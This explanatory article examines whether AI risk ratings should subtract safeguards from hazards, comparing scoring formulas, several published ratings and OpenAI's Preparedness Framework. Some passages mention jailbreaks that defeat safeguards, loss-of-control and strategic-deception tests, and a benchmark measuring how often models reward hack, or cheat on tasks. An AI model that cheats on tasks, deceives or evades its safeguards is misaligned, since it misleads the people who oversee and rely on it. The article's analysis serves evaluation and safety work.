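# Should safeguards be subtracted from hazards in a single AI risk number?

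## What does it mean to subtract safeguards from hazards?

An AI risk rating is a published score, grade or level for how much harm an AI model could do. Developers rate their own models, and outside groups rate models from all developers. A model's hazards are the dangerous things it is able to do, and its safeguards are the obstacles its developer has put in the way of people who would misuse those abilities. A rating can report the hazards, the safeguards, or both side by side. It can also net them, which means subtracting the safeguards from the hazards and reporting only what remains.

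The basic terms come from safety engineering, where a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, applies this definition to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk, by contrast, as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. In AI, the hazard is usually a capability, such as being able to find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, but it can also be a tendency, such as a disposition to deceive users. A safeguard, or mitigation, is anything meant to keep a hazard from causing harm, such as training that makes the model refuse, input and output filters, monitoring, limits on access, security against theft, or company policy.

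For example, the water in a garden swimming pool is a hazard, and a fence with a self-closing gate is a safeguard. Gross risk is the risk of a child drowning if there is no fence, and net risk is the risk with the fence up. Risk managers also call these inherent and residual risk, and AI developers often write "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation".

The owner could instead fill in the deep end, which reduces the hazard itself and so lowers both gross and net risk. Safety standards rank this kind of measure first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the reasoning behind an ISO/IEC hierarchy of protective measures, which is that protection built into the product itself tends to last, while even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed. For a language model, keeping dangerous material out of the training data is like filling in the deep end, if it works, and filtering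 the model's answers is like putting up a fence. A rating that shows only net risk can be the same for a shallow pool and a deep one with a good fence.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company judged that without safeguards people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and divert them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar split for the versions released that November. Because Fable and Mythos have the same underlying capabilities, they should have the same gross rating but different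 net ratings. The net rating describes a deployment with particular safeguards and users, so it can change overnight even if the model is not retrained.

"Net" has another meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with this one. Some developers ask how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks or other models, which is usually called marginal risk. Meta's safety framework uses "net new" outcomes in this sense, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practice. Marginal risk subtracts the risk that already exists without the model, and a rater can calculate it with or without accounting for safeguards.

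### Three ways to net

Most numerical ratings are composite indicators, which are single scores made by putting several measured components on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. A university league table is a familiar example. A net risk score is a composite indicator in which hazards raise the total and safeguards lower it. The formula that combines the components determines how far good safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability (specialists call this compensability). There are three main kinds of formula.

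Three fictional models illustrate the differences. Model A has a capability score of 25 out of 100, and its safeguards stop 20% of harmful attempts. Model B has a capability score of 80, and its safeguards stop 75%. Model C has a capability score of 50, and its safeguards stop 50%.

**Multiplication** gives a net score equal to the capability score times the leak rate, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. Model A leaks 80% of attempts, so its net score is 25 × 0.80 = 20. Model B leaks 25%, so its net score is 80 × 0.25 = 20. Model C leaks 50%, so its net score is 50 × 0.50 = 25. A and B tie even though B is more than three times as capable as A, and C looks slightly worse than either.

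**Subtraction** deducts a credit for safeguards from the hazard score. The result depends on how the rater sets that credit. If it is the portion of the capability that the safeguards block (5 points for A, 60 for B, 25 for C), subtraction gives the same results as multiplication. More often, the rater scores safeguards on a separate scale and subtracts that score. The Fault Line's *Systemic Risk Monitor for Frontier AI Labs*, a small independent web project, works this way, though it rates the fragility of AI companies rather than the danger of their models. It adds up scores on six dimensions, including dependence on computing power and exposure to policy, then subtracts a seventh score for resilience, so one point of resilience cancels one point on any other dimension.

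If the rater subtracts one point from the same three models' capability scores for each percentage point of attempts stopped, A and B both score 5 and C scores 0. C looked worst under multiplication but now looks perfectly safe. If the rater subtracts only half a point for each percentage point, A scores 15, B scores 42.5 and C scores 25, so A and B no longer tie, although the models have not changed. Subtraction can also produce negative scores. A model with a capability score of 10 and safeguards that stop 60% of attempts would score −50 at one point per percentage point, which is hard to interpret as an amount of risk.

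**Re-rating** uses levels in place of a formula. The rater places the model on a scale such as low, medium, high and critical, first without its safeguards and then with them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first such framework, which it has since revised, described a plan to run the same evaluations on the model with and without mitigations and give each version a level. In a sample scorecard with made-up entries, persuasion fell from medium to low because the mitigations reduced the model's persuasive power from that of typical human writing to that of a low-quality article. Model autonomy also fell from medium to low. OpenAI described post-mitigation risk as its way of tracking the "net output" of capability growth and safety work, and it would deploy only models whose post-mitigation level was medium or below.

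The scorecard had a column for each level, so the re-rating alone hid nothing. Re-rating becomes netting, as the term is used here, when a publisher drops the first column.

Levels are easier to defend than decimals when the evidence is thin, but they are coarse. If we divide the 100-point scale into four equal bands, starting at 0, 25, 50 and 75, and apply them to the multiplied scores, Model B drops three levels, from critical to low, and Model A drops one, from medium to low. Five points are enough to put Model C at medium, one level above the other two. In practice, developers seldom use a formula to set levels. The Frontier Model Forum reports that people use judgement to weigh capability tests, the expected effect of safeguards and the resilience of society when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

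| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 25 | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful attempts stopped | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| Leak rate | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| **Net score (capability × leak rate)** | **20** | **20** | **25** |
| Subtraction, full credit | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtraction, half credit | 15 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Level before and after safeguards | Medium, low | Critical, low | High, medium |

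The key scores are 20, 20 and 25, shown in bold. Multiplication is the most defensible numerical form because it cannot produce a negative score and it gives a safeguard more credit when the hazard is larger. However, it has two pitfalls.

One problem is that safeguards can be counted twice. The formula needs the model's capability without safeguards, but the public version may refuse the tasks that would reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, testing "helpful-only" versions that lack the trained refusals. OpenAI's 2023 plan went further and called for versions fine-tuned (given extra training) for the particular misuse. If a rater tests Model B with its safeguards on, records a capability of 20 when the true figure is 80, and then multiplies by the leak rate, the result is 5 instead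 of 20 because both the test and the leak rate account for the safeguards.

The calculation should also count what a user gets from a blocked attempt. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the remaining hazard includes whatever that weaker model is willing and able to do. If Model B similarly fell back to a model that scores 10 on the same scale and has no safeguards, Model B's net score would be 80 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 27.5, which is higher than Model C's.

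### Do safeguards work, and should the score show only what is left?

Arguments about netting often conflate two questions. One is whether safeguards reduce real risk, and they can. In Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Those tests involved no attempt to bypass the classifiers, so they show only that the classifiers work when nobody tries to get past them. Tests that did include such attempts provide better evidence. An external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating the safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The safeguards are therefore a real obstacle, though probably not a permanent one.

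Whether a published score should show only the remaining risk is a question about what to tell people. Someone can believe that Fable 5's safeguards are excellent and still want to see a gross score, which measures the model's capability without them. The gross score and the net score, which measures the risk that remains after safeguards, serve different decisions. A school choosing a chatbot mostly needs to know what its pupils could get out of it. A security team guarding the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) has to plan for a thief who runs the model without filters. OpenAI's 2023 framework used both levels. The post-mitigation level governed deployment, while a pre-mitigation level of high was enough to require tighter security, so that nobody could escape the mitigations by stealing the model. A reader who sees only the net score also cannot tell whether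 dangerous capability is building up behind the safeguards, a problem known as capability overhang.

### Estimates of harm and index scores

We have not yet said what "20" means. It could be an estimate of something in the world or the result of arithmetic on test scores.

Suppose the capability score is the percentage of unblocked attempts that succeed. Out of 100 attempts to misuse Model A, 80 get past the safeguards and a quarter of those succeed, which makes 20. Out of 100 attempts on Model B, 25 get past and four-fifths of them succeed, which also makes 20. Read this way, the net score has a meaning that anyone could check, at least in principle: successful misuses per 100 attempts. It is still not expected harm. For that, the rater needs two more quantities:

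expected harm = number of attempts × leak rate × success rate × damage per success

Models A and B tie on the product of the two middle terms. Their expected harm is equal only if they also attract the same number of attempts and each success does the same damage, and there is little reason to expect that of models so far apart in capability. Anthropic expected people to work hard at breaking Fable 5's safeguards because what they protected was valuable. If Model B draws three times as many attempts as Model A, and each success does five times the damage, its expected harm is fifteen times as large, even though the two net scores are identical. Strong safeguards might also discourage attackers, which would lower that figure. The net score of 20 doesn't account for differences in the number of attempts or the damage from each success.

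Real capability scores are usually a step further from harm than this. They tend to be results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and Bengio and colleagues point to consistent gaps between AI agents' benchmark results and what the agents do reliably in real work. They add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A leak rate measured on a fixed list of harmful prompts has a similar weakness, because real attackers can write new ones. The product of two such scores is an index score. It may well go up when risk goes up, but a model with a score of 40 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a score of 20.

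For most AI hazards, raters do not yet have the data to publish a real estimate of harm. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical rates of component failure, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that developers commonly use model capability as a proxy for risk. A published net score will therefore usually be an index rather than an estimate of harm. An index with a fixed method can still track one model family over time or flag a release that deserves a closer look. But incidents cannot prove an index wrong, as they can an estimate, unless its makers have said what a score of 20 predicts.

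## Which published AI ratings net safeguards, and which keep them apart?

Six ratings of AI models, products and companies have "risk", "safety" or "hazard" in their names. Only one, from Concordia AI, clearly combines a score for dangerous capability with one for safeguards. The other five mostly leave dangerous capability out of their headline figures, which doesn't mean they report it separately.

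A rater can also net safeguards without using a formula. If testers question a product while its filters are running, the result already reflects the filters, and nobody has to specify a leak rate. Whether a rating nets safeguards therefore depends on both what goes into the total and whether the safeguards were on during the tests.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (a model escaping human direction). It publishes a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index.

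The capability benchmarks cover skills such as exploiting software flaws, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and planning cloning experiments. The safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands 31 jailbreak methods and how honest it is. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, models showed high capability and weak safeguards in biology. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting protocols. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%.

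Concordia does not give the formula for the Risk Index in its announcement of these results. The formula matters because multiplication and subtraction can rank the same models differently, as they did with Models A, B and C. Still, the results suggest that safety offsets capability in the index. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat human experts at planning cloning experiments and GPT-5 came close to them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences (71.5 against 79). GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks.

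The headline finding was that, over a year, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This maximum cannot fall when a safer model is released, but a single model with a higher index raises it. It tracks the worst model on the platform, and the typical model's index may have changed quite differently.

The top scores on the component tests in cyber offence rose by quite different amounts: about 66% for exploiting software flaws (from 55.4 to 91.7), 60% on a set of hacking challenges (from 25 to 40), and 28% for knowledge about cyberattacks (from 68.9 to 88.0). We can't tell from the index's 31% rise alone whether it was held down because the most capable models were well guarded or because averaging diluted the larger gains.

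The same applies to the trends Concordia found in other model families. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Grok's index rose sharply in loss of control, and Hunyuan's rose steeply in biology. A fall could come from better refusals or from a weaker new model, and a reader needs the other two scores to tell which.

Concordia does plot capability and safety separately, and it marks a "Risk Pareto Frontier" on the plot. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. In economics, a Pareto frontier usually marks the best options, but this one marks the worst. Most of the models on it were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

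Models A, B and C from the earlier example would all be on this frontier, because each step up in capability comes with better safeguards. The plot flags all three without assuming how many points of safety make up for a point of capability, so it can't show which is worst. A single index can identify the worst model, but only after someone chooses that number.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, later announced a report for the first quarter of 2026, under a headline about improving safeguards against misuse and stagnating safety against loss of control. Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the platform in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. A jump of that size could come from more capable models, weaker safeguards, or a change in scoring in the new version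 of the platform. Here the Capability Score and the Safety Score would be more useful to a reader than the Risk Index.

Models that anyone can download pose a further problem for a net index. Concordia's first report found that these open-weight models were generally on par with closed ones in both capability and safety. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse when the weights are open. Users can train the safeguards away and pass the altered model on, and the developer can neither see this nor take the model back. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

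If an open model and a closed model have identical capability and safety scores, an index built only from those scores would rate them as equally risky. By Tse and colleagues' argument, the open model is riskier and its safeguards deserve less credit.

### Scores for how models behave

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, also publishes a different "Risk Index" on its AI Dashboard. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures how useful a model is at answering virology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and another measures how well it resists jailbreaks. A third compares the model's confidence on difficult academic questions with its accuracy. The other three look for lying under pressure, strategic deception and deliberate harm, the last two in text-based games.

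These six are mostly tests of conduct, and none of them measures whether a model could break into a computer network. The virology test comes closest to a net measurement, because a model could presumably be unhelpful either by refusing or by not knowing the answer.

Because the index is a plain average, a good result on one test can fully offset a bad result on another. If a model's jailbreak score gets 30 points worse and its overconfidence score gets 30 points better, the index does not change. When the index launched in late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 33.6. A model could get that average by scoring 33.6 on all six tests, or by scoring the maximum of 100 on one and about 20 on each of the others. The second set of scores would be much more worrying if the 100 were for jailbreaks.

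This average leaves out capability, so safeguards cannot offset it. The dashboard ranks models for capability on separate leaderboards, one for text and one for vision. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both and ninth on the Risk Index, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place across the two and came first for safety. Because the rankings are separate, a buyer could see that the two models were similar in ability but very different in conduct. However, the capability tests cover skills such as coding, abstract reasoning and navigation, which give little direct evidence of how much a model could help someone plan an attack.

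Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduced one of the index's five tests, likewise argues that a good safeguard has to stop an attacker without making the model useless to everyone else, because the knowledge needed to make a harmful chemical agent can also be used for protection or teaching.

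This index therefore trades off refusals against usefulness and leaves out dangerous capability. It is a weighted mean that favours refusals. For example, if refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers (an invented weighting), a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that answered everything would score 33.

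Under any weighting, a model that knows how to make a nerve agent would get the same score as one that doesn't if both refused and answered equally often. A weak model that readily gave out useless instructions would score worse than both, although it would be the least dangerous of the three.

Artificial Analysis is careful about which safeguards it credits. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself. It leaves out the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests to these open-weight models, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. This partly addresses Tse and colleagues' concern. But trained refusals still count in an open model's favour, and an attacker with enough skill and computing power could remove those too.

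The index is also deliberately narrow. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as those involving chemical weapons or child abuse, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. A high score is evidence only about refusals in that area. Artificial Analysis also plots both the index and the refusal rate against its measure of general intelligence. This is a form of separate reporting, although general intelligence is only a rough stand-in for dangerous capability.

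Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has no overall score. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, runs 17 benchmarks of its own and had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often safeguards break, although it presents the tracker as a test of harmful capabilities. Each of these two benchmarks reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

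These percentages measure how often the safeguards fail, while the hazard depends on what the model can provide when they do. A 1.4% failure rate in a model that could guide a novice through every step may be worse than a 5.7% rate in a model that makes serious mistakes. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards broke about four times as often per attempt as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that doesn't show that Gemini 4 Neon is the more dangerous of the two, let alone four times as dangerous.

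Other Gray Swan benchmarks measure hazards in the usual sense, as tendencies of the model itself. One measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. So the word "hazard" covers both the model's own tendencies and the failure rate of its safeguards. Gray Swan lists each result under its own name, so a careful reader can tell the two apart.

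Leaving out a total also avoids comparing averages from different sets of tests, since Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. The drawback is that people choosing a model must decide for themselves how much a weak chemical safeguard matters compared with a tendency to cheat. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, concentrates on safeguards and publishes a leaderboard of them.

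### Ratings of products and companies

Of the six ratings, Common Sense Media's comes closest to the textbook definition of risk. The US nonprofit, which advises families about media and technology, rates AI products used by children and teenagers as minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable risk to inform parents. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers judge how likely a harm is and how serious its consequences would be, then look up the combination in a table.

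Common Sense Media's rating is net of safeguards because its testers use the product as a child would. Where possible, they set up accounts for children or teenagers with the age-appropriate protections turned on. The rating does not include a separate measure of what the underlying model could do without those protections. This is reasonable for a parent. Common Sense Media says it rates the effect on children today, not possible future harms.

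The table also limits how far a safeguard can lower the rating. A severe harm is rated unacceptable at every likelihood except the lowest, "unlikely", where it is rated high. So a filter that makes a severe harm rarer can lower the rating by only one level, whereas with a multiplied score, a good enough filter can bring almost any hazard's score close to zero. Safeguards can lower the rating further for less serious harms. A harm with "considerable" consequences goes from high to low as it becomes less likely.

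Common Sense Media gives each product a level on eight principles, such as safety, fairness and responsible use of data, but it does not average them to get the overall rating. It says averaging would let strengths in some areas offset failures that could lead to a child's death. A severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall level, however well the product does elsewhere. The testers also set minimum standards for the most serious harms, such as the current requirement that a product detect at least 95% of clear disclosures that a user is in crisis.

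A rating can subtract safeguards from hazards without letting a strength in one area offset a harm in another. Common Sense Media credits each safeguard against the harm it prevents, and does not let good data practices make up for a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Its ratings lose some precision because they rest on the judgement of researchers and advisers, who also consider how many children use the product and whether a family can turn a feature off. Another team could reasonably reach a different level from the same evidence. The institute that does the testing also takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, although it says it keeps full editorial independence.

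The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and graded each area, choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

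| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Most of the indicators concern what a company does, not what its models can do. A developer gets credit for testing thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders test its models and paying people who find flaws. It could in principle get full credit for a test that revealed an alarming capability. Anthropic can therefore come first in a report whose introduction describes the "unprecedented ability" of the company's Mythos system to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

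The area for current harms counts results from several safety benchmarks, including those of the Center for AI Safety. The two ratings therefore overlap, so good results on both are not independent evidence. Within each area, a reviewer can also let a strength offset a weakness, and because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't see how much this happened.

A low grade can mean poor practice or poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents, reporting and a company survey. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey, and they took the bottom four places. Taking part is one of the indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives reviewers less to credit on the others. Not answering may well reflect how seriously these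 companies take safety, but the index cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that does more than it discloses. Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. The outside panel somewhat reduces the concern that this advocacy biases the grades, but the institute still chose the indicators.

Company grades like these are even less like a net risk score than a refusal rate is, because they cover promises and procedures as well as working safeguards. For example, the reviewers criticised several companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only the written safety frameworks of twelve developers.

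### Opposite blind spots

Capability scores don't show how well a model is guarded, and safety scores that ignore capability don't show how dangerous it would be without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, contains an example with four older models. The researchers first measured each model's chemistry knowledge with questions relevant to weapons. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied.

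| Model | Chemistry knowledge | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

o1's refusal score is close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its knowledge score is close to GPT-4o's. Multiplying the two columns gives GPT-4o a net score of 35 to 38 and the other three scores below 12. This helps someone deciding which chatbot to offer the public, because GPT-4o was the most likely to give out the information. But the net score is close to the refusal score and barely reflects o1's greater knowledge, which would matter if someone stole the weights or broke the safeguards.

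Most of the published ratings, like a safety score alone, don't show how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Of the six organisations, only Concordia AI includes a score for dangerous capability itself in its headline figures. The Center for AI Safety and Artificial Analysis show general ability alongside their safety results, which helps, but a model can be good at coding and puzzles without being equally good at virology. A rater can therefore avoid subtracting safeguards from hazards and still not tell readers how large the hazard is before safeguards.

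A rating's title is a poor guide to whether it nets safeguards. "Risk" can mean capability offset by safety, an average of bad conduct, or the likelihood and severity of harm to a child. "Safety" can mean well-judged refusals or responsible management, and "hazard" can mean a leak rate. A company could do well on one of these ratings and badly on another, and both ratings could be correct.

| Rating | What it measures | How the parts combine | Do safeguards offset dangerous capability? |
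|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Dangerous capability and safety of models | One index; announcement gives no formula | Apparently yes, but both parts also appear separately |
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Mostly bad conduct and weakness to jailbreaks | Plain average of six tests | No; general capability has its own rankings |
| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Weighted mean that favours refusals | No; the trade-off is with usefulness |
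| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safeguard failures and bad tendencies | No overall score | No |
| Common Sense Media, risk assessments | Likelihood and severity of harm to young users | Judgement; a severe harm can decide the rating | Yes, because testers leave protections on, but only up to a limit |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Mostly company practices | Average of seven experts' grades | No; companies get credit for testing capability |

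## How do AI developers and regulators report risk before and after safeguards?

Outside raters mostly test the product that the public gets. Developers can also test a model with its safeguards switched off. Unlike raters, they also decide whether to release the model, how closely to guard its weights, and whether to continue training it. OpenAI's documents show how it tied those decisions to gross and net risk, meaning risk before and after safeguards. The company adopted this scoring in December 2023, dropped it sixteen months later and gave some of its reasons.

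### OpenAI's before-and-after score

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In each category, OpenAI set a limit on the risk level after mitigation for deploying a model, and a looser limit on that same level for developing it further.

| Level after mitigation | Could OpenAI deploy the model? | Could OpenAI develop it further? |
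|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | Only to make it safer |

OpenAI could therefore keep training a model rated critical before mitigation if mitigations lowered its rating by one level, and could release it if they lowered the rating by two. A high rating before mitigation, or a forecast of one, was enough to trigger tighter security. The rating before mitigation also helped OpenAI choose which mitigations to build.

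In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a newly trained model is rated high for persuasion risk before mitigations. OpenAI delays the release until mitigations lower the rating to medium, and it protects the weights from groups that might want to steal them, such as foreign disinformation operations. The pre-mitigation rating stays high, so the security remains in place after the release.

OpenAI applied the limits to each category separately, so a low risk rating for persuasion could not offset a critical rating for cybersecurity. It also counted access restrictions as mitigations. The rating of a model too dangerous for the public might fall to medium if only trusted organisations could use it.

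The weak point was OpenAI's plan to measure the risk level after mitigations by rerunning the capability tests. Under this plan, mitigations counted as reducing risk if they made the model look less capable. That makes sense for a mitigation that removes an ability, but it is a poor way to test one that restricts access to an ability the model still has.

### Why OpenAI dropped the second score

In the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to repeat the capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, and wrote that it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead.

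The change log doesn't explain the flaw, but the likely problem is that the second round of tests could miss what a model would do once jailbroken. Suppose a model can answer 80 out of 100 dangerous questions, and training it to refuse cuts that to 3. The model would look almost harmless in the second round, but someone with a working jailbreak might still get most of the 80 answers. OpenAI had intended to look for the worst known case in that round too, but capability tests are designed to find out what a model can do, and breaking a safeguard takes different methods.

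Rerunning a capability test with safeguards in place can also underestimate how much they reduce risk. Identity checks, account bans and human investigators may all prevent harm without changing any answers on the test.

In another change log entry, OpenAI wrote that safeguards can take many forms and that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". The reason for keeping capability and risk separate is that a model's risk can fall while it stays just as capable, so a capability scale is the wrong place to record the reduction.

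OpenAI also removed the levels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. But medium had been the highest risk level at which a model could be deployed. The change left OpenAI with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and no scale for the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that reaches High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI judges the safeguards either sufficient or not, and doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be.

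### Two reports and one verdict

Two documents replaced the scorecard. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the first, the Capabilities Report, as a renamed version of the scorecard, but the report continues only the half that covered risk before safeguards.

For this report, OpenAI tests something close to a helpful-only version of the model, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

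The second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to the safeguards against it, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. It also assesses residual risk, so OpenAI still makes a net judgement. OpenAI now bases that judgement on an argument about particular safeguards, whereas in 2023 it planned to base it on a second run of the capability tests.

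The evidence in a Safeguards Report would be hard to turn into a single leak rate. OpenAI's examples include how often testers succeed with a given amount of resources, how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. These measures have different units, and a good result on one may matter little if another is bad. For example, fast repairs help little when a single successful misuse would be a catastrophe.

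OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, reads both reports. The change log describes the group's task as assessing "residual risk in tracked areas, net of safeguards". The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

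The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI could therefore reach a different verdict on the same model with the same safeguards because of a competitor's release.

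OpenAI gives the public less information than it gives the committee. For major releases, it commits to publishing its capability evaluations, its reasoning for the decision and, if the model is beyond the High threshold, information about safeguards. It may shorten or redact this material. It doesn't commit to publishing the residual-risk assessment, although its reasoning for a release should reflect that assessment.

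### What a Critical rating does

In the 2025 framework, the capability level alone determines which protections a model needs. A High level in any tracked category requires stronger security. In biology and chemistry, a High level also requires safeguards against misuse before an external release. In cybersecurity, it requires those safeguards, plus safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully if OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

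The company's Astra model was the first test of this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. This monitoring is mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as an earlier model, Sol, so the gross figure (risk before safeguards) determines how much OpenAI spends on monitoring.

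By September, OpenAI had decided to rate the model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published the rating while it was preparing stronger safeguards for a release.

Under the 2025 scheme, those safeguards cannot change Astra's Critical rating, and OpenAI judges whether they are good enough for a Critical model. Under the 2023 scheme, OpenAI would have had to show that they lowered Astra's second level from critical to medium. Readers can see from the 2025 rating how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, even if OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

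This scheme may not last. When OpenAI reported the early evidence about Astra, it also announced that it was rewriting the framework because the existing version no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### Risk tiers and safety cases

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and presented the new document as an application of that framework to specific regulations.

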